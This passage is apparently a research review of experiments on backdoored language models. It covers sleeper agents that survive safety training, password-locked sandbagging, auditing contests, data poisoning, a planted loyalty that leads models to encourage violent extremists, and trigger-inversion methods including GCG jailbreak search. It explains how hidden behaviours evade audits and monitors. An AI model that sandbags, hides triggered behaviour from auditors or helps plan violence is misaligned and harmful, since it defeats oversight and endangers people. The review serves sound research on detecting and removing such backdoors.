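Hubinger's team expected adversarial training to work. They had planned to show that developers could remove the behavior if they found examples of it, and then to argue that a deceptive model might not provide any. They collected prompts that lacked the deployment tag but tricked the model into giving the hostile phrase, for instance by telling it that it was now in deployment and had a great opportunity to misbehave. After the team added these prompts to the training data, the model at first gave the hostile phrase on about 10% of training prompts, then learned to answer them properly. When the team tested it with the real tag, it still gave the hostile phrase 100% of the time.

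The written reasoning suggests why. Early in training, the models took the trick prompts as a chance to misbehave. Later they noted that the tag was missing, concluded that they were not in deployment, and behaved well. The models without written reasoning reached the same 100% rate, but Hubinger said nobody knows exactly why.

A model could fit the adversarial examples equally well by never using the hostile phrase or by using it only when the real tag was present. Every penalized example lacked the tag, so the training did not favor the first behavior over the second.

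Adversarial training has made the model harder to catch for a tester who doesn't know the tag. If one prompt in ten brings out the phrase before this training, 30 prompts have a 96% chance of exposing it. Afterward, the same 30 prompts will probably expose nothing. Lamerton and Roger's sunset backdoor also leaked onto inputs without its trigger, and such leaks are among the few clues available to someone who cannot guess a password. A developer who trains on every failure that testers report may remove these clues without removing the backdoor.

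### Later attempts to repeat the result

*Sleeper Agents* used models from the Claude 2 generation, which outsiders could not examine. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* rebuilt the hostile-phrase experiment as closely as possible with two open models, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). All five backdoored versions gave the phrase every time the tag appeared.

Fine-tuning on ordinary good answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five models and failed on the other four. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on answers written in the style of a pirate, which eliminated or nearly eliminated the phrase in four of the five. They suspect that the pirate style spread to prompts with the tag and displaced the planted response. But the backdoor came back when they trained the models to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed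 it.

Several other findings make a single before-and-after test hard to trust. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor disappeared early and returned as training went on. The speed of removal also depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Tripling the rate removed the backdoor in less than a tenth as many steps. The more aggressive training also made the models lose some general ability. Only an 8-billion-parameter version resisted both methods, which is weak evidence against larger models holding on to backdoors better. The researchers note that the original study compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning.

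They also tried ordinary fine-tuning on three sleeper agents that others had trained, and it removed all three backdoors with little loss of ability. They conclude that installing a backdoor that survives further training may be harder than *Sleeper Agents* suggested, though they do not call the original result wrong.

In a Google DeepMind experiment, Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025, *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*) trained a 1.8-billion-parameter Gemini model to answer one particular prompt with code containing a fixed encryption key. After further fine-tuning on clean coding examples, no part of the key appeared in any answer. Lin and colleagues point out that their test was stricter than Hubinger's, because it required the exact key, while Hubinger's counted any vulnerable code as a success for the sleeper agents. A strict test can miss a backdoor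 that is damaged but not removed, but that probably did not happen here, because the planted answer had also become extremely improbable. However, the model was very small and the clean examples were unlike the planted one, so the result is weak evidence about large models or broader behaviors.

Partial removal may be the most common result. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found that ordinary fine-tuning of coding agents with 3 to 30 billion parameters cut the attack success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and that subsequent reinforcement learning left it roughly unchanged. A weakened backdoor is harder to detect than a strong one, even for a tester who guesses the trigger. At a 7% success rate, a tester who tries the correct trigger ten times will see nothing almost half the time.

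### News as a trigger

The date trigger in *Sleeper Agents* is easy to test for, because anyone can type a later year into a prompt and compare the code. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, which Sara Price and colleagues published later in 2024, used a condition that is harder to fake. Their models misbehaved when they were given news headlines about events after the end of their training data. An attacker might like this trigger because it stays dormant during training and early testing, then activates when newer headlines reach the model, without anyone having to deliver a password.

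Safety fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers worked well against the headline backdoors but not against simpler triggers, although the gap was smaller in the larger model that the team tested. A plausible explanation is that the model can recognize a fixed tag exactly but has to judge from the content whether a headline is from the future. It will misclassify some old headlines as new, and training on good answers to those headlines also weakens the planted response.

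If this explanation is right, training on similar inputs should also disrupt other semantic triggers, which the model has to infer, more easily than exact-string triggers. But these models were modest in size, and a larger model may better distinguish the trigger from similar inputs.

### Abilities behind a password

A password can also hide a model's abilities. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform at full ability only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For example, without the password, a coding model with 7 billion parameters wrote programs about as badly as one with 1 billion. The setup represents an auditor or developer testing a model that may have hidden skills.

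The researchers then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password by fine-tuning the model on correct demonstrations. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 did not do much better than four. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Demonstrations on some topics also unlocked performance on others, even when each topic had its own password.

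The method depends on good demonstrations. When they came from a mediocre model, the locked model improved but stayed below its real ability, and adding more demonstrations did not close the gap. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and needs no demonstrations, recovered most of the coding skill but often failed in mathematics, where the locked model almost never produced a correct solution to reward.

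One example undid a password lock, while a whole course of safety training in *Sleeper Agents* left the deployment tag working. The results differ because the bad behavior appears on different inputs. A password-locked model performs badly on ordinary questions, so every correct demonstration contradicts what it has learned. A sleeper agent already answers ordinary questions well, so more good answers give training almost nothing to correct. A loyalty that activates for one person resembles the sleeper agent, so a developer could train it away with a few examples only if those examples included that person.

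### A contest between hiders and auditors

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models they had locked, but an auditor has to find out, without wrongly flagging models that aren't locked. The UK government's AI Security Institute, working with FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested how well auditors can do this. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest. Sandbagging means deliberate underperformance.

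One team prepared five models, two of which had learned to sandbag by imitating a weaker model under certain conditions. One, code-named Cedar, did this on many kinds of test unless it received a password. The other, Oak, did it only on hacking exercises, and its trigger was the number of spaces indenting the list of available tools. The remaining three models were harmless, but two had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as double negatives or sudden switches into Greek. A second team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

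In the first round, this team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and applying probes, which detect signs of deception in a model's activations. It judged one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and wrote that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. The probes did point to one of the sandbaggers, but they also gave false alarms, so the team did not rely on them.

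For the second round, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct demonstration raised its scores so sharply that the team now caught it. The team also cleared one of the harmless models, but it lost confidence in its earlier, correct suspicion of Oak. Its final score was two out of five, still worse than guessing. The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on a hacking exercise, which a later check showed would probably have exposed Oak.

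After it was revealed which models were sandbagging, Taylor and colleagues found that training on one correct demonstration restored both sandbaggers' full performance, provided it came from a kind of test on which the model was underperforming. Demonstrations from other tests did not help. Training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. They therefore recommend that developers train models on correct demonstrations before measuring their abilities, whether or not they suspect sandbagging.

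That advice is better suited to measuring ability than to finding a culprit. Basani, Tan and Li warn that audits that fine-tune a model may erase the deceptive behavior they are supposed to measure, giving an illusion of success. An auditor who wants evidence should keep an unmodified copy of the model.

The contest had one team of auditors and five models, or ten counting an easier practice game in which questioning the models was mostly enough. That is too few to estimate a detection rate. The results do show that detection depends heavily on the effort put into hiding, since auditors who coped with careless hiding lost badly to people who had thought about what auditors would look for.

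### How little poisoned data it takes

In the experiments so far, the attacker controls the model's fine-tuning. An outsider would have to slip poisoned documents into the text a developer collects from the web, and many researchers assumed that larger models would require proportionally more of them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed into the training data 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

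The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data for the 13-billion-parameter models. That is the same order of magnitude as the 287,000 tokens in Banerjee and Aarne's filtering example, which assumed that the number needed would not grow with model size. The results directly support that assumption for models up to 13 billion parameters, but the largest current models are far bigger, and nobody has published a test of this kind on them.

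Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Again, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. The models still refused when the prompt contained a similar but incorrect trigger, so a tester who came close to the right string would not have known they were close.

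Producing gibberish is about the simplest behavior to plant in a model. A general loyalty would probably take more data, as Joe Kwon argues, and it would also have to last through further training. When the researchers planted a different simple backdoor, a switch from English to German, and then continued training on clean text, the attack success rate slowly fell. The rate of decline depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, but they tested only three variants, too few to explain the pattern.

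### From planted triggers to real ones

A single surviving backdoor is enough to disprove the claim that safety training removes backdoors, and *Sleeper Agents* and its partial replications report several. These experiments cannot show how often anyone tampers with a real model, because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. The survival rates are also hard to generalize, because they describe particular combinations of model, trigger and training, and the Llama experiments show that a small change in the combination can reverse the result.

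Hubinger compares such models to laboratory mice infected with a disease to test treatments, which may or may not work in people. The comparison fits planted loyalties better than models that become deceptive by themselves, because an attacker would also install the behavior deliberately. But an attacker might not install it the way most of these experiments do, by fine-tuning a finished model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues investigate whether adding it this way makes hidden behavior unrealistically easy to find for methods that look inside a model. Hubinger has the same reservation about a probe that could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. In a toy version of the password experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

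The triggers are also simpler than the ones that matter most for hidden loyalties. A tag, a year or an indentation is either present or absent, and the planted response is usually the same each time. None of these models had to recognize a person or work out what would serve that person's interests.

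## Experiments with a loyalty to one named politician

In an experiment published in May 2026, Lamerton and Roger trained models that do have to recognize a person. They used versions of the open model Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each trained model acts like an ordinary assistant until a user expresses extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would help one particular politician. It then encourages the user, sometimes with practical steps toward violence or sabotage. Their blog post about the experiment gives examples in which the politician is Emmanuel Macron. A violent supporter of Macron gets help, a discouraged but peaceful supporter gets advice about joining lawful organizations, and a violent supporter of Giorgia Meloni gets a refusal.

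The trigger therefore depends on both the views the user expresses and the politician under discussion. The model does not infer the user's identity, so any tester who expresses the triggering views while discussing that politician can activate it.

### How selective the loyalty is

The training set contained about 60,000 invented conversations. Some showed the loyal behavior, and the rest were negative examples, in which one of the two conditions was missing and the model refused. Lamerton and Roger also trained a fourth model, which had 7 billion parameters, without the negative examples.

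They tested the models on new conversations written by a language model that had not written any of the training data. A judge model read each conversation turn by turn and counted the conversation as an activation if any answer showed the loyal behavior.

| Model | Both conditions present | Right politician, wrong kind of user | Extreme user, another politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 70% | 2% | 1% |
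| 7 billion | 69.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 32 billion | 70% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 7 billion, no negative examples | 77% | 22% | 19% |

Selectivity is how often the model behaves properly in conversations that lack a trigger condition. It was between 97.5% and 100% for the three main models.

The model trained without negative examples was much less precise. It activated in 39% of conversations with extremists who wanted to harm the politician. It also activated in 9 of 17 conversations about one similar politician, but in none of 11 about another. These unintended activations would give a tester a clue to the hidden loyalty.

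High selectivity makes the loyalty hard to notice in ordinary use, because meeting only one of its two conditions reveals little. A tester who asks about the politician gets normal answers, and one who poses as a violent supporter of someone else usually gets a refusal, so both tests appear to pass. If a tester always poses as a violent extremist but picks the politician at random from 100 candidates, each conversation has a 0.7% chance of activating the loyalty. The tester would need about 430 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The behavior would be rarer still in ordinary use, because few customers discuss plans for political violence with a chatbot.

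### What the auditors knew and how they asked

Lamerton and Roger ran their audits at five levels of knowledge, to separate the difficulty of confirming a suspicion from that of forming one.

| Level | What the auditor knew | What the auditor was looking for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | Any hidden objective |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | The politician, the condition and the behavior |
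| 3 | The kind of user who activates the loyalty | The politician and the behavior |
| 4 | The politician, but not the kind of user | The condition and the behavior |
| 5 | Both the politician and the kind of user | Confirmation |

At every level, they tried five question-based techniques:

- **Direct interrogation:** the auditor asks the model whom it serves and when.
- **Assistant prefill:** the auditor writes the start of the model's answer, for example a half-finished sentence about its loyalty, and the model has to continue it.
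- **Scratchpad prefill:** this works the same way, but the opening looks like private notes that the model is making before it answers.
- **Base-model generation:** the auditor removes the chat format and gives the model plain text to complete, in the hope that it will reveal something it would conceal when acting as an assistant.
- **Model-completed user turns:** the auditor writes the first message, and the model then writes both sides of the conversation, in effect interrogating itself.

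Each technique had ten handwritten prompts per level, and the model answered each prompt three times, giving 30 answers per technique at each level. A judge model checked the answers, and Lamerton and Roger reviewed every one it flagged. They needed strict criteria because models under pressure often invent hidden loyalties. A confession counted only if it named the right politician, the right kind of user and the encouragement of extreme acts. Of the 106 answers the judge flagged, 71 passed the review.

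Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, the automated auditing agent. They gave it instructions suited to each level, ran 20 audits of each model at each level, and read the transcripts to check whether the loyalty had activated.

### What the audits found

At levels 1 to 3, none of the five techniques detected the loyalty in any model. Some succeeded once the auditor knew who the politician was, as the detection rates for the three main models show.

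| Technique | Level 4: 1.5B | 7B | 32B | Level 5: 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct interrogation | 10% | 17% | 10% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Assistant prefill | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 13% |
| Scratchpad prefill | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 17% |
| Base-model generation | 3% | 0% | 13% | 3% | 20% | 17% |
| Model-completed user turns | 10% | 0% | 7% | 13% | 10% | 3% |

The highest rate at level 4 was 17% (five of 30 answers). Lamerton and Roger describe detection as low overall, which is true of any single question, but an auditor can ask many. Across the three models, 21 of 450 answers at level 4 revealed the loyalty. At that rate, an auditor who named the right politician would need about 63 questions for a 95% chance of at least one revealing answer. Testing 25 high-priority principals this way would take about 1,600 questions, fewer than the number of sessions in Anthropic's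 automated audit.

Lamerton and Roger could recognize a true confession because they had planted the loyalty themselves, but an auditor who gets three different confessions from a model can't check them that way. However, the clean versions of the three models never gave an answer that passed the review in 750 attempts each, so an auditor with a clean version for comparison would have some idea which confessions to take seriously.

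Petri also did poorly without full information. The loyalty did not activate in any of its audits at levels 1 to 3, and its automated scores did not reliably distinguish the trained models from clean ones at levels 1 to 4. At level 5, the loyalty activated in 40% of audits of the smallest and largest models and 50% of audits of the middle one. The rate was 70% for the model without negative examples.

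### Clean models that looked loyal

Petri also got loyal-looking behavior from the clean 1.5-billion-parameter model in 70% of level 5 audits, compared with 40% for the trained version. The loyal behavior is helping with a harmful request, which a small model with weak safety training often does even without a loyalty. The negative examples had taught the trained model to refuse similar requests, so it could seem safer than the original. With only 20 audits of each model, the difference could be chance, since the 95% intervals are roughly 48% to 85% for the clean model and 22% to 61% for the trained one. Still, an auditor who compared only the amount of harmful output could easily suspect the wrong model.

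An auditor can address this problem by changing the politician's name. A model that helps any extremist should respond similarly whichever politician the extremist supports, whereas a loyal model should respond differently when the extremist supports the politician it is loyal to. Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 Petri audits on the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians. Results for the politician the model was trained to favor stood out on three of the four scores, which measured things such as cooperation with misuse.

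They ran the same check with the five question-based techniques. The detection rate was 18% for the right politician and 4% to 8% for the others, with 50 answers each. These samples are small, and the intervals overlap. An auditor checking a list of names should therefore expect some apparent confessions for the wrong politicians, at rates not far from those for the right one at level 4.

The prewritten conversations give much stronger evidence of a specific loyalty. The three models activated in about 70% of conversations about the politician they were loyal to and in at most one of 100 about eight others. But an auditor could write such conversations only if they already knew the activation condition. When Lamerton and Roger tried the name swap with Petri at level 4, the loyalty activated too rarely to show any difference.

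A difference found by swapping names also does not prove that anyone planted it, so the auditor should run the same swap on a clean version of the model, if one exists.

### How much the zeros prove

By the 3/n rule, zero detections in 30 answers is consistent with a true detection rate of up to about 10%, and Lamerton and Roger's own intervals extend to 11%. Pooling the five techniques gives 150 answers per model and level, which lowers the upper limit to about 2%. Both limits assume that the answers are independent, but each set of 30 came from only ten prompts. If each prompt always worked or always failed, the effective sample size would be ten, and the true share of successful prompts could be as high as 26%.

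The strict criteria also make the zeros look worse for auditors than they are. The judge was instructed to reject a confession that named the right politician but described the wrong activation condition. This helps avoid false alarms, but an auditor at level 2 would find it useful if one politician's name came up repeatedly, and could investigate further.

Petri may have failed at level 3 mostly because it tested the wrong politicians. Suppose each audit picked one of 100 politicians at random, and the loyalty activated half the time when the pick was right. Twenty audits would then have only about a 10% chance of activating it at all, so zero activations would be the expected result even if the model did nothing to hide the loyalty. In that case, testing more names would help more than writing better questions.

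Some audits missed the loyalty because their conversations never activated it. With full information (level 5), Petri activated the three main loyalties in 40% to 50% of audits, compared with about 70% of the prewritten conversations. The gap was larger for three more 7-billion-parameter models, whose training mixed the poisoned examples into ordinary chats. Their loyalties activated in 55.5% to 64.5% of prewritten conversations, but in only 0%, 15% and 0% of level 5 Petri audits.

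Those two models apparently did not respond to the extremists Petri simulated as the type of user they had been trained to encourage. Lamerton and Roger suggest that the models may have been too small to generalize, the invented training conversations too poor, or the negative examples too effective at making the models cautious. They expect that a well-resourced attacker could fix this, which would make the real threat more serious than their results suggest. But a model that responded to more kinds of extremist would also respond to more of the ones a tester simulates.

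*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* states that people can already train open models to have loyalties that evade black-box audits. Lamerton and Roger's results support this for auditors who do not know the principal and ask a few dozen questions. The results are weaker evidence about an auditor who has a good list of names and can ask thousands of questions, and they do not cover methods that look inside the model.

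### Finding the loyalty in its training data

Lamerton and Roger trained the sunset backdoor into the same 7-billion-parameter model, using a fixed seven-word trigger and a short declaration of love for the politician as the response. The backdoor began to work between 640 and 832 training examples and succeeded every time by 896. The loyalty needed the whole set of about 60,000 conversations to reach a success rate of roughly 70%. About 65% of those conversations were examples of loyal behavior, and these alone were more than 40 times as many as the 896 examples for the backdoor.

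They attribute the difference to the complexity of the behavior. That is plausible, but the loyalty, unlike a declaration of love, also had to overcome the model's training against helping with violence. Either way, the result fits Joe Kwon's expectation that loyalties need more data.

Lamerton and Roger tested whether a monitor could find the poisoned examples. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate 100 random conversations from each of the three diluted training sets on a scale from 1 (fine) to 5 (very concerning).

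| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

A random sample of 100 would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations respectively, so the monitor gave its top rating to between a third and a half of the poisoned ones. That may be enough, because each poisoned example shows an assistant helping to plan political violence, and Lamerton and Roger argue that a single one should set off a full investigation. A reviewer would have needed to read at most seven conversations to find one.

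The method would be less useful if poisoned conversations were much rarer. In each of the three samples, the monitor also gave its top rating to two harmless conversations, about 2% of the harmless ones. At the same rates, a million conversations with 100 poisoned ones would produce about 20,000 false alarms and perhaps 40 correct detections. Lamerton and Roger think a better prompt could reduce the false alarms.

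A subtler loyalty would also produce less obvious examples. A conversation in which an assistant describes one government's policy a little too kindly might get a rating of 1. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data can remain effective even after defenders who know how the attack works filter or paraphrase it.

Lamerton and Roger conclude that developers will probably need data monitoring and white-box audits in addition to questioning. Banerjee and Aarne recommend the same combination and want developers to test models at every stage of training.

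### Conditional behaviors in a wider benchmark

Lamerton and Roger studied one type of loyalty in one family of models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing methods on a broader set of 56 models based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviors and was trained not to admit it. Some behaviors, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others are conditional. One model subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to users who say they are researchers at Anthropic.

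An auditing agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. With ordinary chat tools, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used a helper model to write many varied texts for the audited model to complete, raised this to 58%. These rates don't measure false alarms, because every model in the benchmark has a planted behavior.

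The agent rarely found the favoritism toward Anthropic researchers by chatting with the model, presumably because it seldom claimed to be one. It did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the agent identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

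Lamerton and Roger used a similar technique and found nothing until they knew the politician. The two experiments differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the different results is effort. Sheshadri and colleagues' tool produced many different openings, and the agent could follow up on anything interesting. Lamerton and Roger used ten fixed openings per level and counted only a full revelation as a success. Asking a suspect model to imagine its own users may therefore work better for finding an unknown type of user than Lamerton and Roger's results suggest.

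It is not dependable, however. Both successes came on versions that had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. On models that had learned their behavior from example conversations and then received the stronger training, no tool raised the agent's overall success rate by more than about two percentage points.

Failures to activate may affect this benchmark as well. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models based on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3. Only seven showed their behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the original model did. An auditor may find nothing in one of the other six because there is little to find. Sheshadri and colleagues' main results come from the larger Llama models, which all showed their behaviors more strongly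 than the original Llama model did.

### When the user is the trigger

None of these models recognizes an individual user. The one that favors Anthropic researchers responds to a claim about the user's employer, which anyone can make. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a similar model that slants its answers on policy when the user claims a connection with the federal government. The phrase "AdminMode:" in *Backdoor4Good* (2026) works as a password, since the model responds to it no matter who types it, although the paper treats it as a sign of the user's identity.

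Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, trained speech models to misbehave in response to a particular person's natural voice. The main target was the actor Judi Dench. The models were trained to replace her words with a fixed phrase and transcribe everyone else normally. On recordings not used in training, one widely used speech model produced the phrase for 90% of Dench's clips and 1.7% of other speakers' clips. For four other actors, the success rate was between 50% and 68%.

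The planted behavior harms the speaker, so it is not a loyalty, but it poses the same problem for testers. However long they talked to the model, they could hear nothing unusual unless one of them sounded like the target. For one actor, the backdoor activated on 11% of clips from the speakers whose voices were most like hers. A transcript of the target's speech would not help, because the trigger is the voice rather than the words.

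A tester who suspected the right person could find the backdoor much more easily. Even if each recording of that person had only a 50% chance of triggering it, independent of the others, playing five would expose it about 97% of the time. Further training on ordinary speech also nearly eliminated the backdoor from that speech model, even without recordings of the target. Such training worked less well on a model that combines speech with a language model, where one of the two backdoors tested largely survived unless the new data included the target's voice.

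The planted response was again simpler than a loyalty. When Krčo and colleagues trained the model to reverse the meaning of whatever the target said, which requires a different change to each sentence, the success rate fell from 90% to 35%.

No published experiment appears to have done the same with typed conversation, where a model would have to recognize one person from writing style, private knowledge or account details and then serve that person. This is the purest case of an identity trigger, and researchers have not measured how reliably a model could learn it or how often an impersonator could set it off.

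## Trigger inversion and its record in official programs and competitions

The auditors in these experiments mostly had to guess what would activate a hidden behavior. With white-box access, an auditor can also try trigger inversion, which starts from a suspected behavior and uses optimization or search to find an input that produces it. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of labels. It is harder to apply to text, and hardest with models that write freely.

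### Neural Cleanse and image classifiers

Bolun Wang and colleagues published Neural Cleanse, the best-known early method, in 2019. Suppose an attacker has trained a road-sign classifier to label any sign with a small yellow sticker as a speed limit. Without the sticker, changing a stop sign's label to speed limit would require repainting much of the sign. With it, an unusually small change is enough to make the classifier give any picture the attacker's chosen label.

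Neural Cleanse takes each label t in turn and looks for the smallest patch that turns pictures of other things into t. The patch consists of a mask m, which has a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and a pattern Δ, which holds the new colors. A picture x with the patch applied becomes (1 − m)·x + m·Δ, so a mask value of 0 leaves a pixel alone and a value of 1 replaces it. Using a set of clean pictures, the tester looks for the m and Δ that minimize

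loss(f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), t) + λ·|m|

The first term is small when the classifier f gives the label t. The second is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels replaced, and λ sets its weight. A pixel's color can change by a tiny amount, so the tester can use gradient descent. The gradient shows how the total would change if each number in the patch changed slightly, and the tester repeatedly adjusts all the numbers to lower the total.

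The search gives one patch size for each label, and an outlier test checks whether any of them is abnormally small. Suppose a classifier has seven labels that need patches of 20, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110 pixels. The median is 95, and the distances from it are 75, 10, 5, 0, 5, 10 and 15, which have a median of 10. Neural Cleanse multiplies this second median by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives a unit of 14.8 pixels. The 20-pixel patch is 75/14.8, or 5.1 units, below the median, while the next smallest is only 0.7 units below. The threshold is 2 units, so the test flags the first label, and that label's patch serves as an estimate of the trigger.

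This test needs several labels. If there are only two, both sizes are equally far from their median, so both always score 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, however small one of them is. The method also assumes that the trigger is small and works on any picture. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US government program, describes image triggers that break these assumptions. One type works only on pictures with a certain label, and another is a color filter over the whole picture.

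Clean classifiers have shortcuts too. For example, a model may learn to associate cows with grassy backgrounds, and an inversion method may then report grass as a trigger for "cow". Inversion is also slow when there are many combinations to try. In one round of the program, which used models that locate several objects in a picture, existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse took about 50 hours per model, but the limit was ten minutes.

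### What changes with text

Tokens cannot be changed gradually the way a pixel's brightness can. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a tester can compute the gradient, which shows how the output would change if those numbers moved slightly. But usually no token has the resulting embedding, so the tester can use the gradient only to choose candidate tokens to swap in, and has to run the model to find out whether a swap helps.

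Ordinary words can also have the same effect as a trigger. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative. Adding "magnificent" to a negative review may well change the result to "positive", as it should in a model with no planted trigger. A search for words that produce "positive" will find many such words before it finds an innocuous planted phrase.

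The largest difference is that a generative model, which writes free text, has no short list of labels. A tester can check a sentiment classifier for both "positive" and "negative", but a chatbot's planted response could have any wording and length. A tester who doesn't know the response has to search for both it and the trigger. If the planted behavior is a loyalty, there may be no fixed response to search for.

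### Searching over tokens

PICCOLO, a method from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, searches over blends of words because gradient descent can't move smoothly from one word to another. It inserts a weighted average of every word in the vocabulary into sample sentences, then uses gradient descent to adjust the weights until the model gives the wrong label. Words that end up with high weights are candidates for the trigger.

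A blend of words may fool the model even if no corresponding real phrase does, so PICCOLO checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the presence of any of the candidate words, rather than trying to rebuild the exact trigger. If the model is, PICCOLO reports a backdoor. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger's length, but learns less about what the trigger is. DBS, from the same team, tries to recover the actual tokens by gradually forcing the blend's weights toward a single token at each position.

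According to Reese and colleagues, PICCOLO reached an AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The models performed standard language-processing tasks with a limited set of possible outputs, such as sentiment classification.

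Another approach keeps real tokens throughout. Greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to find jailbreaks, works as follows:

1. The tester chooses a target output, such as the opening words of an answer that complies with a harmful request, and adds a string of arbitrary tokens to the request.
2. The gradient gives, for each position in the string, a list of replacement tokens that might make the target more likely.
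3. The tester makes a batch of new strings, each with one random swap from these lists.
4. The tester runs the model on every string in the batch, keeps the one that makes the target most likely, and returns to step 2.

Running the model in step 4 filters out bad candidates that the gradient produces. But the method needs a target output, and it can find strings that work on models nobody has tampered with. If GCG finds a string that makes a model comply with a harmful request, the string may be only a jailbreak rather than a planted trigger. GCG also failed on a large set of planted triggers in a later benchmark.

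A language model can also propose candidate triggers. In *BadLLM-TG*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a 70-billion-parameter model read text from a poisoned training set and suggest changes to clean text that would make the suspect model give the planted label. The larger model then revised its suggestions based on the suspect model's loss, which measured how well each one worked. This approach can describe triggers that no fixed string captures, such as a biblical writing style or a particular sentence structure.

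Retraining on the altered texts with their correct labels cut the average attack success rate from 93% to 14%. This measures how well the backdoor was removed, not how well the trigger was recovered. The suspect models were small text classifiers, and Zhang and colleagues had the poisoned training data, which most outside testers would not have.

### Telling a trigger from a persuasive word

In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li and colleagues tried to find the trigger "Tell me seriously" in ten small sentiment models, five of which were poisoned. Their method scores every token, keeps the best 20, adds further tokens to these in every order, and again keeps the best 20 sequences. It penalizes candidates whose activations resemble those of real reviews with the target label, so that words that normally signal that label rank lower.

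The word "seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens in all five poisoned models. The full phrase ranked first in one model and second in another. However, Li and colleagues had used the original model, from before the fine-tuning that planted the backdoor, to exclude about 3,000 strongly positive and 3,000 strongly negative tokens from the search. An auditor who has only the suspect model can't do this.

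Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, removed this need with a better penalty. Their score for a candidate trigger z and target label t is

J(z) = M(z) + λ·C(z)

and lower scores are better. M is the average probability of the correct label minus that of t when z is added to texts that belong under other labels. It is low when z pushes the model strongly toward t. C measures how closely the shift that z causes in the model's activations matches the direction from those texts to texts that really belong under t. A persuasive word should move the activations in that direction, whereas a planted trigger reaches the label by another route.

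In one poisoned model, "Effective" had the best M of any single token, 0.241, while "seriously" ranked 830th with 0.798. But C was 0.327 for "Effective" and only 0.100 for "seriously". With λ set to 50, their scores became 16.6 and 5.8, which moved "Effective" down to 2,354th place and "seriously" up to second.

Li and colleagues compared the new method with PICCOLO and DBS on 4-billion-parameter models that sorted questions into seven topics. The trigger was again "Tell me seriously". Where the table gives two results, the first is for ten backdoored models whose poisoned examples had correct labels, and the second is for ten whose poisoned examples had false labels.

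| Method | Backdoored models found, out of 10 | Clean models flagged, out of 10 | Trigger tokens recovered, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, token search | 10 and 9 | 1 | 25 and 30 |
| PICCOLO | 1 and 0 | 0 | 2 and 1 |
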